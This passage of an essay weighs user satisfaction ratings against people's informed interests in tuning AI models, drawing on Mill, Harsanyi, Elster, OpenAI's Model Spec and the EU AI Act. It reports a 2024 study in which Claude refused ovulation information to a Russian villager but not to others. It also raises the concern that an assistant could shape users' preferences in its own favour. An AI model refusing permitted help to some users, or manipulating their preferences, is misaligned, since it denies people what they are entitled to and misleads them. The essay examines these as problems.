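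Developers respond to such preferences. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats, among other things, and directly reflected user feedback. In January, the company had shortened another model's default thinking time because it observed that users prefer faster responses. Both changes may well have been improvements, since many caveats are useless and waiting is annoying. However, users notice a delay or a tedious caveat immediately, but they may never notice a missing warning or a mistake that more thinking would have caught.

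One reason to look beyond ratings is that people get used to what they have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster illustrated what philosophers call *adaptive preferences* with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty may seem content because they have learned to want little. Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument about women who had grown up with no sense that they were entitled to better treatment. Likewise, if an assistant has always handled a user's language badly, that user might give a thumbs-up to an answer that an English speaker would reject, because it was better than the last one.

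The assistant may also have helped create the preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while they interact with AI systems. If so, a high satisfaction score doesn't show whether an assistant respects people's preferences or has changed them in its own favor.

Harsanyi's partial solution was to count only the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind to choose. He also excluded malicious preferences, such as a wish to see others suffer. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), Robert Goodin similarly defended filtering people's preferences before basing public decisions on them. Under such a filter, the widowed professor's relief at hearing that he should sell his house at once would count for little, because grief isn't a good state of mind in which to choose.

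*Informed preferences* seem to support the bleach warning, but if the novice knew all the facts, she would already know about chlorine gas and wouldn't need the warning. The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want for their actual, uninformed self. The informed novice would surely want her actual self to get the warning.

### The case against preferences as the target

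Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that even informed preferences are the wrong target for an assistant. They accept that informed preferences help when someone merely lacks a fact. But people also change what they value, as when someone practises an art form until they come to love it. The later preferences may not be better informed than the earlier ones in any sense, in which case the facts can't settle which an assistant should serve. Serving whatever the person wants at the moment isn't neutral, because it could lead the assistant to push them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

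Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would treat ratings as evidence of what people value and train an assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits it may not know what the user wants and explains a hard choice without pretending one option is best. It can also put the user's deeper values ahead of an immediate request. On this approach, a thumbs-up for the short bleach answer shows the novice likes brevity but doesn't show that leaving out the warning was good assistance.

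Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people whom a system affects to negotiate the standards it follows. This leaves the weighting problem unsolved, since someone still has to decide who takes part and how to settle disagreements. They reply that people can agree on a few principles more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Where no agreement exists, developers could follow the norms that people would hypothetically accept, but someone would then have to guess what people who weren't consulted would say.

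Public consultation can give a voice to people who never rate anything, but only if the organizers find them, which is difficult in practice. In February 2025, OpenAI reported early pilot studies on its Model Spec with about 1,000 people and acknowledged that these did not yet reflect broad perspectives. The company later gathered more public input through a process called Collective Alignment, which led to some of the changes it made to the spec in September 2025.

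The philosopher H. E. Baber, however, defends preferences and denies that people who settle for little usually have distorted ones. Baber argues that most of them are making the best of bad options and would take a better one if they could, so their choices don't show what they want most. On this view, their situation is bad because it leaves many of their preferences unsatisfied, so there is no need to replace their judgement with someone else's.

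Baber's argument fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models seldom offer raters a traditional reply, so a rater's choice may not show what they would have liked best. A developer can often learn more by offering a better option and asking again than by guessing at the user's true interests. This works less well for the bleach answers, because the novice saw the better one and turned it down. She couldn't tell what the extra sentence was worth to her.

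### Is the warning paternalistic?

Overriding someone's choice for their own good is *paternalism*. Harsanyi was wary of it, even though he filtered preferences. He held that a person's own wants and preferences are the final test of what is good for them. A developer who discards ratings in favour of people's "real interests" gains a great deal of power over them and a convenient excuse for ignoring their complaints.

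Mill, the most famous opponent of paternalism, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may not force an adult to do something merely because it would be good for them. But he thought the law could require a warning label on poison, since no buyer could wish not to know it was dangerous. By this standard, a line about chlorine gas doesn't wrong the novice, because she still gets her instructions and can ignore the warning. Refusing to explain how to use bleach would be much harder to defend.

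Mill's argument is weaker when a user has asked an assistant to leave out safety warnings because she cleans bathrooms for a living. She knows what she is giving up, so leaving the warning out respects an informed choice. The novice asked only for short answers, and an assistant that remembers this preference shouldn't treat it as a choice to go without a warning about chlorine gas.

Warnings also take time from everyone who doesn't need them. If a sentence takes five seconds to read, 10,000 readers will spend about 14 hours on it in total. That time is well spent if it prevents one poisoning, but not if it only prevents one faded towel. And if every answer contains ten warnings, people will stop reading them, including the one about the gas. Users who complain about caveats are therefore sometimes protecting other users' interests as well as their own.

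Paternalism may also burden some users more than others. An assistant that tries to protect novices has to guess who they are, and it may guess from poor English or a humble job. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested Claude in 2024, it refused to tell a Russian villager when ovulation occurs but told everyone else. A developer who replaces users' ratings with their presumed interests could therefore harm the marginalized users that the first argument is about. Giving everyone the same short warning avoids the need to guess who is a novice.

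### What OpenAI's rules imply

The October 2025 Model Spec ranked instructions by authority. Root rules came first, and nobody in a conversation could override them. OpenAI's system-level rules came next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on its models, then those from users. Guidelines came last, and context alone could override them. OpenAI placed as many instructions as possible at this level, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

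For ChatGPT, OpenAI also promised easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and it did not let personalization override anything ranked above a guideline. So ChatGPT could learn that the novice liked short answers, but it still should have mentioned the gas. OpenAI encouraged outside developers to follow these principles but did not require them to, so people who used its models through another company's app had a weaker guarantee.

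OpenAI updated its Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, then reorganized it on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the new version on five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and showing care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations and memories as evidence of what a person intends and prefers.

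This is closer to informed preferences than to maximizing thumbs-up ratings, because an answer can please someone without helping them understand anything. But the five values concern how a model should treat people, and none of them specifies how much weight OpenAI should give a daily user's rating compared with an occasional user's. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. Conflicts between what a user likes and what she needs are often difficult.

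OpenAI is stricter about emotional reliance. In October 2025, it added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them depend emotionally on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. The section sets a limit on what the assistant should do, rather than giving lonely users' interests extra weight in an average, and no number of satisfied users is supposed to outweigh that limit. Such limits don't depend on how many people object, so they suit the problem in the second argument, where a small group rewards answers that harm it.

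Since December 2025, the Spec has also contained principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the assistant should involve trusted adults when there is a credible risk. This resembles giving priority to vulnerable people, though OpenAI applies it to how the assistant behaves and not to how much teenagers' ratings count.

OpenAI gave experts more say in how its model responds to mental distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts, which led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. Relying on experts makes sense here, since someone in the middle of a delusion can't easily judge a reply that confirms it. The figure measures how well the model met OpenAI's own standards, and it doesn't show how many users felt better or recovered sooner.

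OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* also offers slight support for counting people rather than messages. It calls for AI that more people can access, understand and help shape. If OpenAI applied that literally when tuning models on feedback, it would give some weight to the interests of people who can't yet use ChatGPT. But this is a general aspiration, and OpenAI could endorse it while still letting heavy users supply most of the ratings.

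### European law on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or another person.

The ban covers systems that have this effect, whether or not they were designed to. This matters because an assistant can learn from ratings to encourage a few users' harmful plans without anyone at the company intending it. It is less clear whether an assistant "exploits" a vulnerability if training happened to reward it for responding to one. It will also often be difficult to show that a chatbot caused significant harm.

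The list of vulnerabilities is also narrower than the group of people at risk. Uğuz argues that the people AI companions may harm share a susceptibility to intense attachment or overreliance, not an identity, and includes the grieving and the socially isolated among them. The ban could protect a lonely 15-year-old because the list includes age, but it might not protect the widowed professor, since he is neither poor nor disabled and the list doesn't include grief.

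Like OpenAI's rule on emotional reliance, the ban sets a limit rather than giving some users' interests more weight. It is closest in spirit to giving priority to the worse off, but it protects them only from serious harm and doesn't entitle them to equally good answers. A company could count ratings by message, by person or by expertise and still comply. An assistant that gave poor tax advice to everyone who wrote in Bengali would probably not violate the ban.
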